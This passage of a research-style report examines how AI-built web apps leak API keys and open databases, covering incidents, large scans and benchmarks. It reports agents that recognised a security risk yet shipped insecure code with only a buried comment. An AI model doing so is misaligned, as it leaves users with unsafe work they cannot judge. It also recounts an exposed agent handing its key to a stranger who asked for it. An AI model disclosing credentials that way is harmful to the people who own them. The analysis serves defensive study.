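The repair was fast, taking just under three hours from the first report, but the maintainer protected some tables and missed others that needed the same rule, and an outside team had to keep finding them. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher who discovered the flaw independently, told Gizmodo that the founder, Matt Schlicht, had planned to have AI try to fix it (*It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*). It is unknown whether AI wrote the fixes.

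Closing the tables did not cancel the tokens, so anyone who had already copied them could still use them. O'Reilly assumed that Moltbook had not replaced the tokens, since replacing them would have locked out every agent, and the site had no sure way to send the owners new ones.

Several accounts misdescribe what leaked. The 1.5 million tokens were Moltbook's own and worked only there, but Captain Compliance reported that they included keys for services like OpenAI and Anthropic, and Intelligibberish made a similar claim in *Moltbook Security Breach*. Wiz found OpenAI keys in plain text in private messages, where agents had shared them. The only credentials Wiz describes in the site's code are the database address and the publishable key, so its findings don't support the claim that Moltbook had embedded OpenAI, Stripe or AWS (Amazon's cloud service) keys there.

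Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). Gal Nagli of Wiz said the app was "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch" (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). The evidence that AI wrote the code is therefore stronger than in most cases. But nobody has published the prompts, so it is unclear whether the assistant left out the access rules without comment or offered them and was ignored. Supabase's permissive default for new tables also contributed.

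### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

In March 2025, Matt Palmer found the same weakness as Moltbook's in many applications made with Lovable, the app builder that Deng and colleagues later included in their audit. Palmer worked at Replit, which sells a competing product. Palmer (2025) recounts in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that the discovery began on March 20 with Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer altered a request that the page made and could then read the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer first thought the visible key was the problem, then realized that it was meant to be public and that the access rules were missing.

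Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to visit the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. Each time a page sent a request to an outside service, the script tried to fetch the whole table instead of just the rows the page needed. It found 303 inadequately protected addresses in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers and payment details. Some tables also contained the developers' secret API keys, so a missing database rule can leak a secret key that never appears in the bundle.

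The 10.3% could be too low, because the script looked only at home pages and never logged in. It could also be too high, because some tables, such as a product list, are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't describe checking each of the 303 for this.

Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21. Lovable acknowledged the email three days later but gave no substantive reply. On April 14 an engineer at another company posted publicly about the same flaw, which makes it harder to dismiss the finding as a competitor's attack. Lovable released a "security scan" on April 24. By Palmer's account, it checked only whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right.

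A month later, Palmer tested Linkable again. The database now enforced its rules for users who had logged in, but not for requests made without a login. Palmer added a record marked as paid without paying. On May 29, 69 days after the first email, Palmer published the flaw. The technical advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), lists no fixed version.

CVE-2025-48757 is an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalog of software flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable through April 15, 2025, that lets strangers read or write the database tables of generated sites. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which is critical.

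NVD also marks the entry as disputed. Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. The first version of the text, preserved in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), did not include this objection.

Lovable may be right about its terms of service, but a customer who has never heard of row-level security can't check for it, and Palmer suspected that many customers hadn't. Lovable's argument is weaker still because inexperienced customers weren't responsible for the same omission on the company's own sites. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, and the showcase also lacked the protection, which is how Palmer got the list of projects.

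### A server-side key behind a broken login

Keeping the key on a server would have prevented the CortexScope loss, but only if the server blocked unauthorized users. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, described a March 2026 incident in which one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal rented server. The server held a METR key for publicly available models. A vibe-coded dashboard in front of it was supposed to require a Google login, but the login check failed open, meaning that when it broke, it let everyone in without any visible error.

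The dashboard was open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its key, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR missed the theft at first because huge volumes of text and odd errors are routine in its evaluations. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. Once staff realized that the increase in usage did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the server, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. METR now requires a security review before researchers put an application online.

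### Two enterprise applications

Gorijala documents leaks in two applications at a large organization with established security checks, but does not claim that AI wrote either one. Both had OAuth client secrets in their bundles. One application served thousands of users, and its bundle also listed the requests its server accepted and the fields each one needed. Gorijala used that list to retrieve user profiles. The list also included a password-reset function. Gorijala reported the problem without taking over an account, so the paper's description of the result as "full account takeover" is a sound inference.

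In the other application, the decryption key was a few lines away from the encrypted configuration. Its developers had kept the secret in an environment file, and the build tool wrote it into the bundle. The organization's scanners found nothing because they searched the source code before the build. Gorijala also found applications whose test versions contained the same credentials as their public versions. Replacing a secret only on the public site would have left the copies in the test versions working.

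Angular, a widely used web framework, accounted for 75 of the 113 applications with exposed credentials. Gorijala blames Angular's recommended way of handling settings, which compiles them into the browser code. An AI assistant that followed Angular's documentation would repeat what these teams did.

### Drawing conclusions from cases

These accounts are good evidence of how a key or a database becomes public and what harm can follow. They can't show how often this happens, because owners whose keys aren't stolen have no reason to post about it, and researchers publish the sites where they found something. Palmer's 10.3% is the closest figure to a rate, but it covers only one company's showcase in March 2025, and Palmer did not scan handwritten Supabase applications for comparison.

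The cases also can't show that a human developer would have done better. Professional teams shipped the client secrets that Gorijala found, and Google had overexposed keys on its own pages. An experienced developer might well have turned on row-level security at Moltbook or questioned the `define` line in CortexScope, but nobody tested this by giving one the same job, deadline and instructions.

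## Counts from live websites and public code

Palmer's script covered 1,645 projects from one company's showcase. Other teams have since searched millions of popular websites, hundreds of thousands of apps made with AI builders, and nearly two billion commits on GitHub. University researchers ran two of these studies. Security companies ran most of the others, and alarming numbers help them sell scanning and monitoring. The published rates range from fewer than one site in a thousand to 98% of sites, mainly because the teams counted different things.

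### Working keys across the web

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful count of secret keys on live websites. It covers the landing pages of 11.9 million hosts under 9.3 million domains, using September 2025 data from HTTP Archive, a public collection of page loads from the sites that Chrome users visit most. HTTP Archive saves every file and reply that a page receives while it loads, including the bundle and anything the page fetches afterwards. Only 5% of the exposures were in the first HTML reply. Leon's scan of Common Crawl worked from static copies and would have missed most of the others.

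The team searched these records with TruffleHog, an open-source secret scanner made by Truffle Security, and then checked with the issuers of keys for 14 services whether each key still worked. The requests change nothing, and the one for AWS returns only the account identifier. The team verified 1,748 credentials on 9,804 sites, or about one site in 1,200.

| Service | Verified credentials | Sites |
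|---|---|---|
| AWS | 283 | 4,693 |
| Stripe | 277 | 322 |
| Telegram | 186 | 257 |
| OpenAI | 181 | 256 |
| Razorpay | 134 | 166 |
| Mailchimp | 124 | 142 |
| GitHub | 119 | 272 |
| SendGrid | 100 | 2,898 |
| Six others | 344 | 798 |

The total of 9,804 is the sum of the last column, so a site that exposed keys for two services counts twice. Shared scripts also inflate the total. One credential in a script from the domain likr.tw accounted for 3,752 exposures because thousands of sites load that script. The number of separate mistakes is therefore much closer to 1,748 than to 9,804.

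JavaScript files held 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles, so at least half of all exposures were in a bundle. The true share is probably higher, because the team identified bundles by marks that popular build tools leave and could not recognize every custom tool. About two thirds of the exposed credentials were in plain text. The rest were in Base64 or in escaped Unicode, which writes each character as a numeric code and is just as easy to reverse.

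Demir and colleagues conclude that most leaks arise when developers build and deploy a site, so a search of the source code would miss them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for their counts, because the team did not examine the sites' source code. The build tool may have inserted a key found in the bundle, but a developer may also have typed it directly into a source file, where a search would catch it.

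When the team wrote to site owners, 40 gave a cause, and eight of them confirmed the build-tool explanation by blaming bundling. One had called a private token `PUBLIC_CLOUDFLARE_TOKEN` by mistake, which is the same mistake as on the chat page but with a different prefix. Another used an add-on for Nuxt, a web framework, that copied every environment setting into the build, including private ones that the browser code never used.

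The 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories. AWS credentials on a major international bank's web page gave full control of several services, including the one where the bank stored its other secrets. Azure credentials in a public JavaScript file belonged to a statewide school-safety system that holds threat assessments of students.

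To estimate how long keys stay public, the team looked for the first 15 characters of each working key in older copies of the same page, up to five years old. The average was 12 months, which could be too high or too low. A snapshot is more likely to include a key that stays up for years than one that its owner removes within a week, which raises the average. But the keys were still public when the team found them, so they were exposed for longer than the team measured.

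The authors describe their overall count as a minimum. They looked only at landing pages of fairly popular sites, and checked keys for only 14 services, although the scanner had reported 557 types of credential. The 14 did not include Supabase, Anthropic or Google, so the three stolen Gemini keys in the previous section would not have been counted, even on a site popular enough for the sample.

The study does not separate sites that AI wrote from the rest, but its dates suggest that AI can't be the main cause. Exposures had lasted an average of 12 months by September 2025, so a typical one began around September 2024, when coding agents were still rare, although some developers may have pasted in code from a chatbot. The sample would not have included small vibe-coded apps with few visitors.

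A Wake Forest University study found a far higher rate in phone apps, which are also client-side software. *Developers beware* (Roberts, 2026) reports that 282 of the 444 iPhone apps the team examined (64%) exposed credentials for the developer's account with a language-model provider. The study is about developers who add AI features to their apps, so the 64% doesn't apply to phone apps in general. It did not measure whether AI had written the code.

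### Keys on sites made with AI builders

RedHunt Labs, which sells continuous scanning for exposed assets, collected about 130,000 published sites from 13 vibe-coding platforms and searched their public files. It reports finding at least one secret on about 26,000 of them, or one in five. The rate for popular sites in general is one in 1,200, which would make AI-built sites about 240 times as likely to expose a secret.

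Most of that difference probably comes from what RedHunt counted as a secret. Its scanners flagged strings that matched known key patterns or looked random, whether or not the key still worked. In the Stanford-led data, only 18% of the strings that looked like OpenAI keys worked.

Some of the keys RedHunt counted may be meant to be public. It lists more than 16,000 Firebase credentials and more than 3,000 for Supabase, and describes them as direct keys to application databases. But Firebase configurations and Supabase publishable keys are public by design. RedHunt does not say how many of the Supabase keys were secret keys, or whether it tested the access rules for any of the databases. If each of these 19,000 credentials was on a different site, they could account for nearly three quarters of the 26,000 sites.

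The firm tested the Google keys it found, and about 300 worked for Gemini. If those were on 300 different sites, the rate is one site in about 430. This is a much better estimate than one in five for how often AI-built sites have the same mistake as the chat page, but it covers only one provider. Even so, it is higher than the rate for all 14 services on popular sites. The comparison is loose because people who use AI builders may add AI features more often than the owners of ordinary shops or news sites do. Some of the 300 may also be old Maps keys that gained access to Gemini later, as in Leon's scan.

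Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, describes a stricter search in its *Methodology*. It examined more than 5,600 public applications from builders such as Lovable and Base44 and reports more than 400 exposed secrets, more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records. According to AppSec Adventures' *How Researchers Uncovered Vulnerabilities in Vibe-Coded Apps* (2025), the team scanned the bundles, tested the running sites passively and kept only findings it was confident about.

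Escape's figures work out to about 7 secrets per 100 applications. Since one application can expose several secrets, the share of applications with at least one can't be much above 7% and may be lower. Even 7% is only about a third of RedHunt's rate for the same kind of site, most likely because Escape checked more strictly.

*We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), by Symbiotic Security, covers sites that used Supabase and were built with Lovable, V0, Bolt.new, Replit or Windsurf. The 98% includes sites with only trivial findings, and about half of the 6,185 findings were low severity or informational. Symbiotic Security, which sells security products, rated publishable keys on 308 sites as high severity, although such a key is harmless if the database rules are set correctly. It found API keys in source code on 24 sites, or 2.2%.

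Excluding public keys and minor findings, these scans found exposed secret keys on between a fraction of a percent and about 7% of AI-built sites. No firm describes its method well enough to narrow that range.

In *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities*, Andrei ran automated scans on 100 public GitHub repositories and reports that 65% had security issues and 58% had at least one critical vulnerability. He also reports that 70% lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests, and he rates that flaw critical. These figures conflict, because if 70% had a critical flaw, the other two percentages are too low. The post's figure of 41% for exposed secrets therefore deserves little weight.

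### Databases that strangers can read

A scan for keys can't detect Moltbook's mistake, because the key in its bundle was supposed to be there. So several teams have tested what a stranger can read with the publishable key, as Palmer did in 2025.

UpGuard, which sells security monitoring, published the largest of these tests, *Everything Everywhere: Systemic Data Exposure in Supabase Apps*, on September 23, 2026. Abbi Labs, which sells scans of AI-built apps and quotes UpGuard's figures in its advertising, summarizes the method in *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. UpGuard gathered about 300,000 websites that use Supabase from the Chrome UX Report and from BuiltWith, a directory of the technologies behind websites. It then requested a table called `users` from each site's database, using the site's public key. Strangers could read tables in 16,326 databases, and 9,104 of those held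 personal data.

If UpGuard relied on that one table name, it would have missed databases whose open tables had other names, such as `messages` for a chat page, and the true number would be higher.

Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard blames applications designed by AI coding agents. Antipov (2026) goes further in the headline *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the app but forgot to close the database"). But UpGuard chose its sites by the database they use, not by who wrote the code. Many developers write Supabase applications by hand, so the total is not a count of AI's mistakes.

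Working with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field found 159,041 projects made with the AI builder Lovable in Common Crawl's records from December 2025 to September 2026. It examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Cornelißen (2026) gives the results in *Lovable-Apps* and notes that the firm sells security checks. Cornelißen also mentions Christopher Helm's May 2026 test of 670 German websites, in which almost half of the Supabase databases were open.

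| Scan | Sample | What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | Projects where a stranger could fetch more than the page needed | 170 (10.3%) |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites that use Supabase | Databases with tables open to strangers | 16,326 (about 5%) |
| UpGuard, same scan | The same sites | Open databases with personal data | 9,104 (about 3%) |
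| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | Pages that send database records before any login | 24,664 (71%) |
| Crissy Field, same scan | The same projects | Pages whose records include email addresses | 7,403 (21%) |

The 71% is not a leak rate, because some sites have to send data to people who haven't logged in, such as a shop's product list or a blog's posts. Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, but Crissy Field warns that some were public contact addresses or test data. It also says that the projects in Common Crawl do not represent all Lovable apps.

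The private data Cornelißen lists includes more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, more than 200,000 chat messages and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. The researchers made only read requests and did not download whole databases, so those collections may be larger than these counts.

The table's figures for Lovable projects, 10.3% in 2025 and 21% in 2026, don't show a trend, because Palmer and Crissy Field used different tests, samples and denominators. Palmer divided by all the projects in the sample, while Crissy Field's 21% counts only projects with a database. Dividing Crissy Field's 7,403 by all 159,041 Lovable projects gives 4.7%, about half of Palmer's figure, but the different tests and samples mean that this doesn't show a real change either.

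A third kind of exposure comes from leaving the app itself open to the public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of the apps. Axios checked several of the exposed apps itself. An employee who didn't know an app was public could leak data this way even if the code had no flaws.

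### Keys in public commits

Unlike live websites, code on GitHub sometimes carries a label identifying the assistant used. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit message listing itself as co-author. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, compared commits co-authored by Claude Code with public commits as a whole.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% from the year before. In a post about the report, GitGuardian says commits rose 43%, to about 1.94 billion. These growth rates imply that new secrets fell from about 15.8 per 1,000 commits in 2024 to 14.8 in 2025, a year when AI-assisted commits rose steeply. The record total is therefore no evidence that the average commit was made less carefully.

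Commits that Claude Code co-authored had a leak rate of 3.2%, about 2.1 times the 1.5% rate for all public commits. That is 17 extra leaks per 1,000 commits. If Claude Code caused all of them, it would be responsible for just over half of the leaks in the commits it worked on.

GitGuardian's "leak rate" also seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, rather than the share of commits that contain a secret. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5%, which matches the baseline. If the rate is calculated this way, one commit with 20 keys counts 20 times, and a few careless projects could raise the figure for Claude Code considerably.

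Even if the assistant had no effect, several differences between the two groups of commits could produce a gap like this one.

The first is experience. GitHub's active developers grew by a third in 2025, and 54% of them made their first commit that year. As an invented example, suppose that beginners leak 4 secrets per 100 commits and experienced developers leak 1, with or without an assistant. If beginners make a sixth of all commits, the overall rate is 1.5%. If they make 73% of Claude Code's commits, its rate is 3.2%. That 73% seems high for a tool that many professionals use, but a smaller share could still explain part of the gap.

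New projects may matter as much as new developers. Programmers usually connect a project to its database, payment service and model provider near the beginning, so early commits offer more opportunities to include a key than later ones. Agents also tend to make large changes at once, which matters because GitGuardian compares rates per commit. If one assisted commit contains as much code as three ordinary ones, assisted code can have a higher rate of exposed keys per commit but a lower rate per line.

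People who use coding agents also have more configuration files that can hold keys. Many connect their agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024, and each connection may need a credential. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them were valid. It notes that popular setup guides recommend writing the key directly into the file. The MCP secrets make up less than 0.1% of the year's total, but they probably come mostly from people who use agents. These developers are also likely to use more AI services, and leaked keys for such services rose 81% to about 1.28 million.

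The baseline mixes handwritten code with AI-assisted code, including commits by Claude Code and other assistants and unlabeled code that people copied from a chatbot. Removing all the AI-assisted code could widen the gap or narrow it. Users can also turn off Claude Code's co-author line, and those who do may be more or less careful than those who leave it on.

GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and can override warnings. That is fair, but the assistant is still partly responsible, because a developer who accepts code without reading it, as vibe coding encourages, passes on any key the assistant wrote in it.

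The two published rates are averages for all of 2025, so they do not show whether the gap grew or shrank as models improved. The Claude Code average is also weighted toward the second half of the year, when most AI-assisted commits were made, while the baseline is spread more evenly across the months. A quarterly comparison would be needed to tell whether newer versions leaked less.

Counts of keys leaked in commits also don't measure leaks in the browser. GitGuardian's count would exclude the chat page's key if the page's `.env` file stayed out of Git, but would include a key in server code if the repository was public, even though no browser receives that key.

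### The missing comparison

None of these teams ran the same scan on similar applications built with and without AI. GitGuardian used one detector for both of its groups, but the commits in the two groups were not similar. Each website scan covered only one group.

Two scans can't be combined to show whether Lovable's projects expose personal data more often than Supabase sites in general, because they used different tests. UpGuard asked for a table called `users` and found open personal data behind about 3% of Supabase sites of all kinds. Crissy Field recorded whatever a page loaded and found email addresses in the records of 21% of Lovable's Supabase projects. The difference in tests could account for the entire sevenfold gap.

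A fair comparison would start with applications of one type, such as Supabase sites with user accounts, that are similar in size and went online in the same months. One team would send the same requests to every site, confirm each key with its issuer, and judge, without knowing how the site was built, whether each readable table was meant to be public.

The builder's experience is the hardest thing to match. If first-time builders who follow a tutorial leak keys as often as those who use Lovable, then the assistant does not make any one person's app less safe. It could still increase the number of leaks, because many people who would have given up on the tutorial can now publish an app. In that case, safer defaults and checks before publication would help more than better code from the model.

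Part of the data already exists. UpGuard could separate the Lovable sites in its sample from the rest, and RedHunt has worked out how to recognize sites made with v0 among the others on the same hosting domain. A group of only handwritten sites is harder to assemble, because a site written with Claude Code and hosted independently may look like any other. Researchers could use only sites whose code hasn't changed since before such tools existed, but the owners of those sites have had years longer to notice a leak and fix it.

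## Experiments on what the assistant writes

The scans in the previous section covered code that different people made for different purposes. An experiment can keep the task the same and change only the request, the model or the agent's standing instructions.

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which serious flaws are common, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot then used a model that is now many generations old, so the figure doesn't indicate how often current agents write vulnerable code.

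### Six apps, each built from two prompts

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, build six small web applications twice. Each was built once from a plain prompt that described what the application should do without mentioning security, and once from the same prompt with ten security requirements added. The requirements included checking on every request what the user may access, storing passwords only as salted hashes, and reading secrets from the environment instead of writing them into the code. They were the same for all six applications and contained no hints about where a particular one was likely to go wrong.

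Each of the twelve applications came from a single prompt in a fresh session, and Andročec did not edit the code. Andročec then scanned and tested them and confirmed 75 of 85 suspected problems.

| Application | Findings, plain prompt | Findings, with security section |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | 10 | 4 |
| Task-management API | 6 | 2 |
| File upload | 8 | 5 |
| Shop with comments | 7 | 3 |
| Contact form with link previews | 9 | 5 |
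| Admin dashboard | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 24 |

The plain versions had both flaws that Andročec rated critical and all 11 rated high. Most of the 24 findings in the other versions were minor configuration problems. Some of these problems came from the container setup that Andročec supplied to both versions, so they raise both totals equally and don't affect the difference of 27.

Hard-coded secrets caused both critical flaws. One was in the task-management API, which used JSON Web Tokens (JWTs). When a user logs in, the server issues a token that names the user and carries a signature made with a secret. Later it accepts any token whose signature is right. In this made-up example, the secret is in the code:

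```js
const JWT_SECRET = "change-me";
const token = jwt.sign({ userId: 1 }, JWT_SECRET);
```

Anyone who knows the secret can run the second line with a different `userId` and take over that user's account. In the admin dashboard, a hard-coded secret let an attacker forge an administrator's session in a similar way.

The added section removed both flaws, but its rule that secrets be read from the environment might not have protected the chat page. An assistant could follow that rule by putting the key in a `VITE_` setting, but the build tool would still publish the key in the page's code. For a web project, the rule should also prohibit sending secret keys to the browser.

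Andročec generated each version only once. The same prompt can produce different code, so luck may explain part of the difference in any one pair. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because if the security section had no effect, all six pairs would favor it only once in 64 tries.

The scoring is a bigger concern, because Andročec worked alone when confirming and rating the findings, apparently knowing which prompt had produced the code. Andročec also checked only briefly that both versions of an application did the same things, so some of the safer versions may have lost a feature. The experiment covered only one model, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and several versions of Claude Fable. Andročec plans a larger study with several models and at least five runs of each version.

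### Replaying 70 flaws from real projects

Deng and colleagues repeated their runs and tested several changes separately. They randomly selected 70 flaws from those they had confirmed in their audit of 200 deployed applications and could reconstruct faithfully. The sample covers seven of the eight causes, excluding hallucination because it is hard to reproduce.

For each flaw, the researchers restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared, usually by going back to an earlier commit. If the commit that introduced the flaw had also changed much else, they removed only the code responsible for the flaw. Then they asked an agent for the same feature again and checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one had returned.

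The baseline used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the agent's default settings and a short request of the kind a non-programmer might write. Seven other conditions each changed one thing. Each condition had three runs for each of the 70 flaws, which makes 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in total.

| Condition | Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The request says the code should be ready for production. | 23 (11.0%) |
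| Security skill | The agent has a set of instructions on security hardening. | 25 (11.9%) |
| Polished | The request asks for well-structured code. | 48 (22.9%) |
| Self-check | The request asks the agent to review its changes. | 50 (23.8%) |
| Baseline | None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol replaces Terra. | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna replaces Terra. | 83 (39.5%) |
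| Professional | The request gives detailed technical instructions. | 96 (45.7%) |

Telling the assistant that the code should be ready for production worked about as well as the security skill, even though the instruction didn't include any specific flaw or protection. It helped most when the request hadn't mentioned the missing protection. Flaws of that kind returned in 4 of 66 runs, compared with 16 of 66 at baseline. The instruction did not help when the request itself called for something unsafe. In those cases, the flaw returned in 3 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline, a difference too small to mean much.

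With the self-check, there were only four fewer flaws in 210 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences from polishing the prompt and switching from Terra to Sol could easily be chance too. Asking an agent to review its changes doesn't tell it what to look for. Andročec reports that research on revision in general is divided. Tony and colleagues found that having a model criticize and revise its own code reduced weaknesses more consistently than other prompting methods, but Shukla, Joshi and Syed found that five rounds of refinement increased the number of critical vulnerabilities.

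The professional prompt nearly doubled the rate. After reading the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions made the agents follow the specification more literally and left less room for their own judgment about security. They advise users to leave out technical details they don't fully understand.

This explanation is plausible, but the prompts may also have described unsafe designs. For example, if the original application kept login tokens in the browser's local storage, a prompt detailed enough to say where the tokens go would have specified the flaw. Deng and colleagues say that every prompt requested the same functionality and none revealed the security criterion, but that doesn't rule out prompts that described unsafe designs.

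Under either explanation, detail in a prompt isn't harmful in itself. Andročec's longer prompts produced safer code because the added detail was about security. A user who wants to specify the technical design could also include security requirements in the prompt, though neither study tested that combination.

In the baseline runs, GPT-5.6 Terra repeated the original flaw 25.7% of the time. All 70 cases were mistakes that some assistant had already made, so this rate doesn't measure how much of an assistant's code has flaws. A newer model probably explains some of the improvement over the original attempts, but some would have happened anyway, because cases chosen for a bad first attempt tend to go better the second time. Deng and colleagues looked only for the original flaw, so a run they counted as safe could contain others, and they don't report whether the requested feature worked.

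Three identical runs gave different results in 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and condition (22%), so a user who gets safe code from a prompt once can't assume that the next run will be safe too. None of the eight conditions eliminated all 70 flaws, and half of the flaws reappeared under at least three conditions.

### Noticing a risk without fixing it

The original flaws returned in 434 runs. In 90 of those (20.7%), the agent named the risk in its log and delivered the insecure code anyway. These runs used the three GPT-5.6 models. The agent often left a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. That might be enough for a programmer who reads the code before publishing it, but a vibe coder may never see the comment.

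The agents may have recognized the risk in more than 90 runs, since an agent doesn't write down everything it could say about its code. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested usually identified the flaws in their own code when asked.

The chat page's code has a visible trace of this problem in the name of the option that the assistant switched on, `dangerouslyAllowBrowser`.

When Sun and colleagues told agents to be careful about security, the agents copied fewer flaws from nearby code but still copied some. Telling them to follow the existing code style, which is an ordinary instruction, made the copying worse. Deng and colleagues recommend that the software around the model block an agent from finishing while a risk the agent has named is unresolved.

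### Why short hints helped less on benchmarks

Two secure-code benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, included short security hints. The gains from these hints were smaller or less consistent than in the experiments above.

*BaxBench* (2025), by Vero and colleagues, has 392 tasks. In each, the assistant writes one of 28 server applications in one of 14 programming frameworks. The researchers test whether the application works and then attack it. One application is a calculator that accepts sums over the internet. An attacker might send it program code instead of a sum, or a calculation so large that it ties up the server.

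In *BaxBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, with 35% of its solutions both correct and secure. Across the models, around half of the correct solutions were insecure on average. A general reminder about security clearly helped only the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem before answering. All of these models are now old, but the result for reasoning models is more relevant to current coding agents, which also reason before they answer.

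*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second benchmark, SusVibes, which is built from security fixes in open-source Python projects. Each task starts with the version of a project from before a fix, with the flawed feature deleted. An agent has to write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the old flaw is back. The current version has 186 tasks from 100 projects, which average 236,000 lines of code.

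The research agent SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Its instructions already included a one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues then added stronger hints:

| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Reminder, and the agent first picks the likely risks from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
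| Reminder, and the researchers name the type of flaw to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The better hint raised the number of secure solutions only from 22 to 28. When the agent had to pick the risks itself, it chose about seven types per task and still often missed the right one.

In SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues showed that naming the type of flaw adds little to the effect of a security reminder. They never ran the agent without the reminder, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reminder itself helped. Andročec cites the paper as evidence that light hints don't improve security, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

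Differences between models can't explain why Andročec's security section did so much better. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from the security company Endor Labs, gives results for many agents on tasks from SusVibes. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same agent and model that Andročec used, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 14.5% of those tasks.

The difficulty of the flaws is a more likely reason. Storing passwords in plain text is a familiar mistake with a standard remedy, which Andročec's list included. Many SusVibes flaws are harder to anticipate. In one task, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that manages login sessions. The code recorded when a session began and how long it should last but never checked whether it had expired, so a stolen login cookie would keep working long after that.

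In another task, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote the password check in Django, a web framework. When an account had no usable password, the new function returned immediately instead of taking as long as a normal check. An attacker could use the difference in response time to learn which usernames exist. A requirement to store passwords safely would not have prevented this timing flaw.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that the rate of insecure code depends heavily on the tasks. In the replay experiment, the old flaw returned in only 26.2% of its runs, although the request didn't mention security. On Endor Labs' tasks, about 70% of its working solutions were insecure even with a security reminder.

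The studies also measured success differently. SusVibes counts a solution as a success only if it is secure and the feature works, whereas Andročec counted flaws, and Deng and colleagues looked for one flaw at a time. A hint that makes code safer but breaks some features will therefore look better in their studies than in SusVibes. Something similar happened when the agent picked its own list of risks. It produced fewer working solutions, but the share of them that were secure rose from 21% to 29%.

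Andročec's tasks are the closer match for someone building an ordinary web app, and a list of concrete requirements is worth adding to the prompt in that case. The SusVibes results are a better guide for changes an agent makes to a large, established project, where a general list will miss more of what can go wrong.

### Scores of newer models

Models have improved considerably on these tasks since Zhao and colleagues ran their tests. The following results come from Endor Labs' benchmark page, Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026), and Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Agents are told to follow security best practices but not that a task involves a known flaw.

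| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% |

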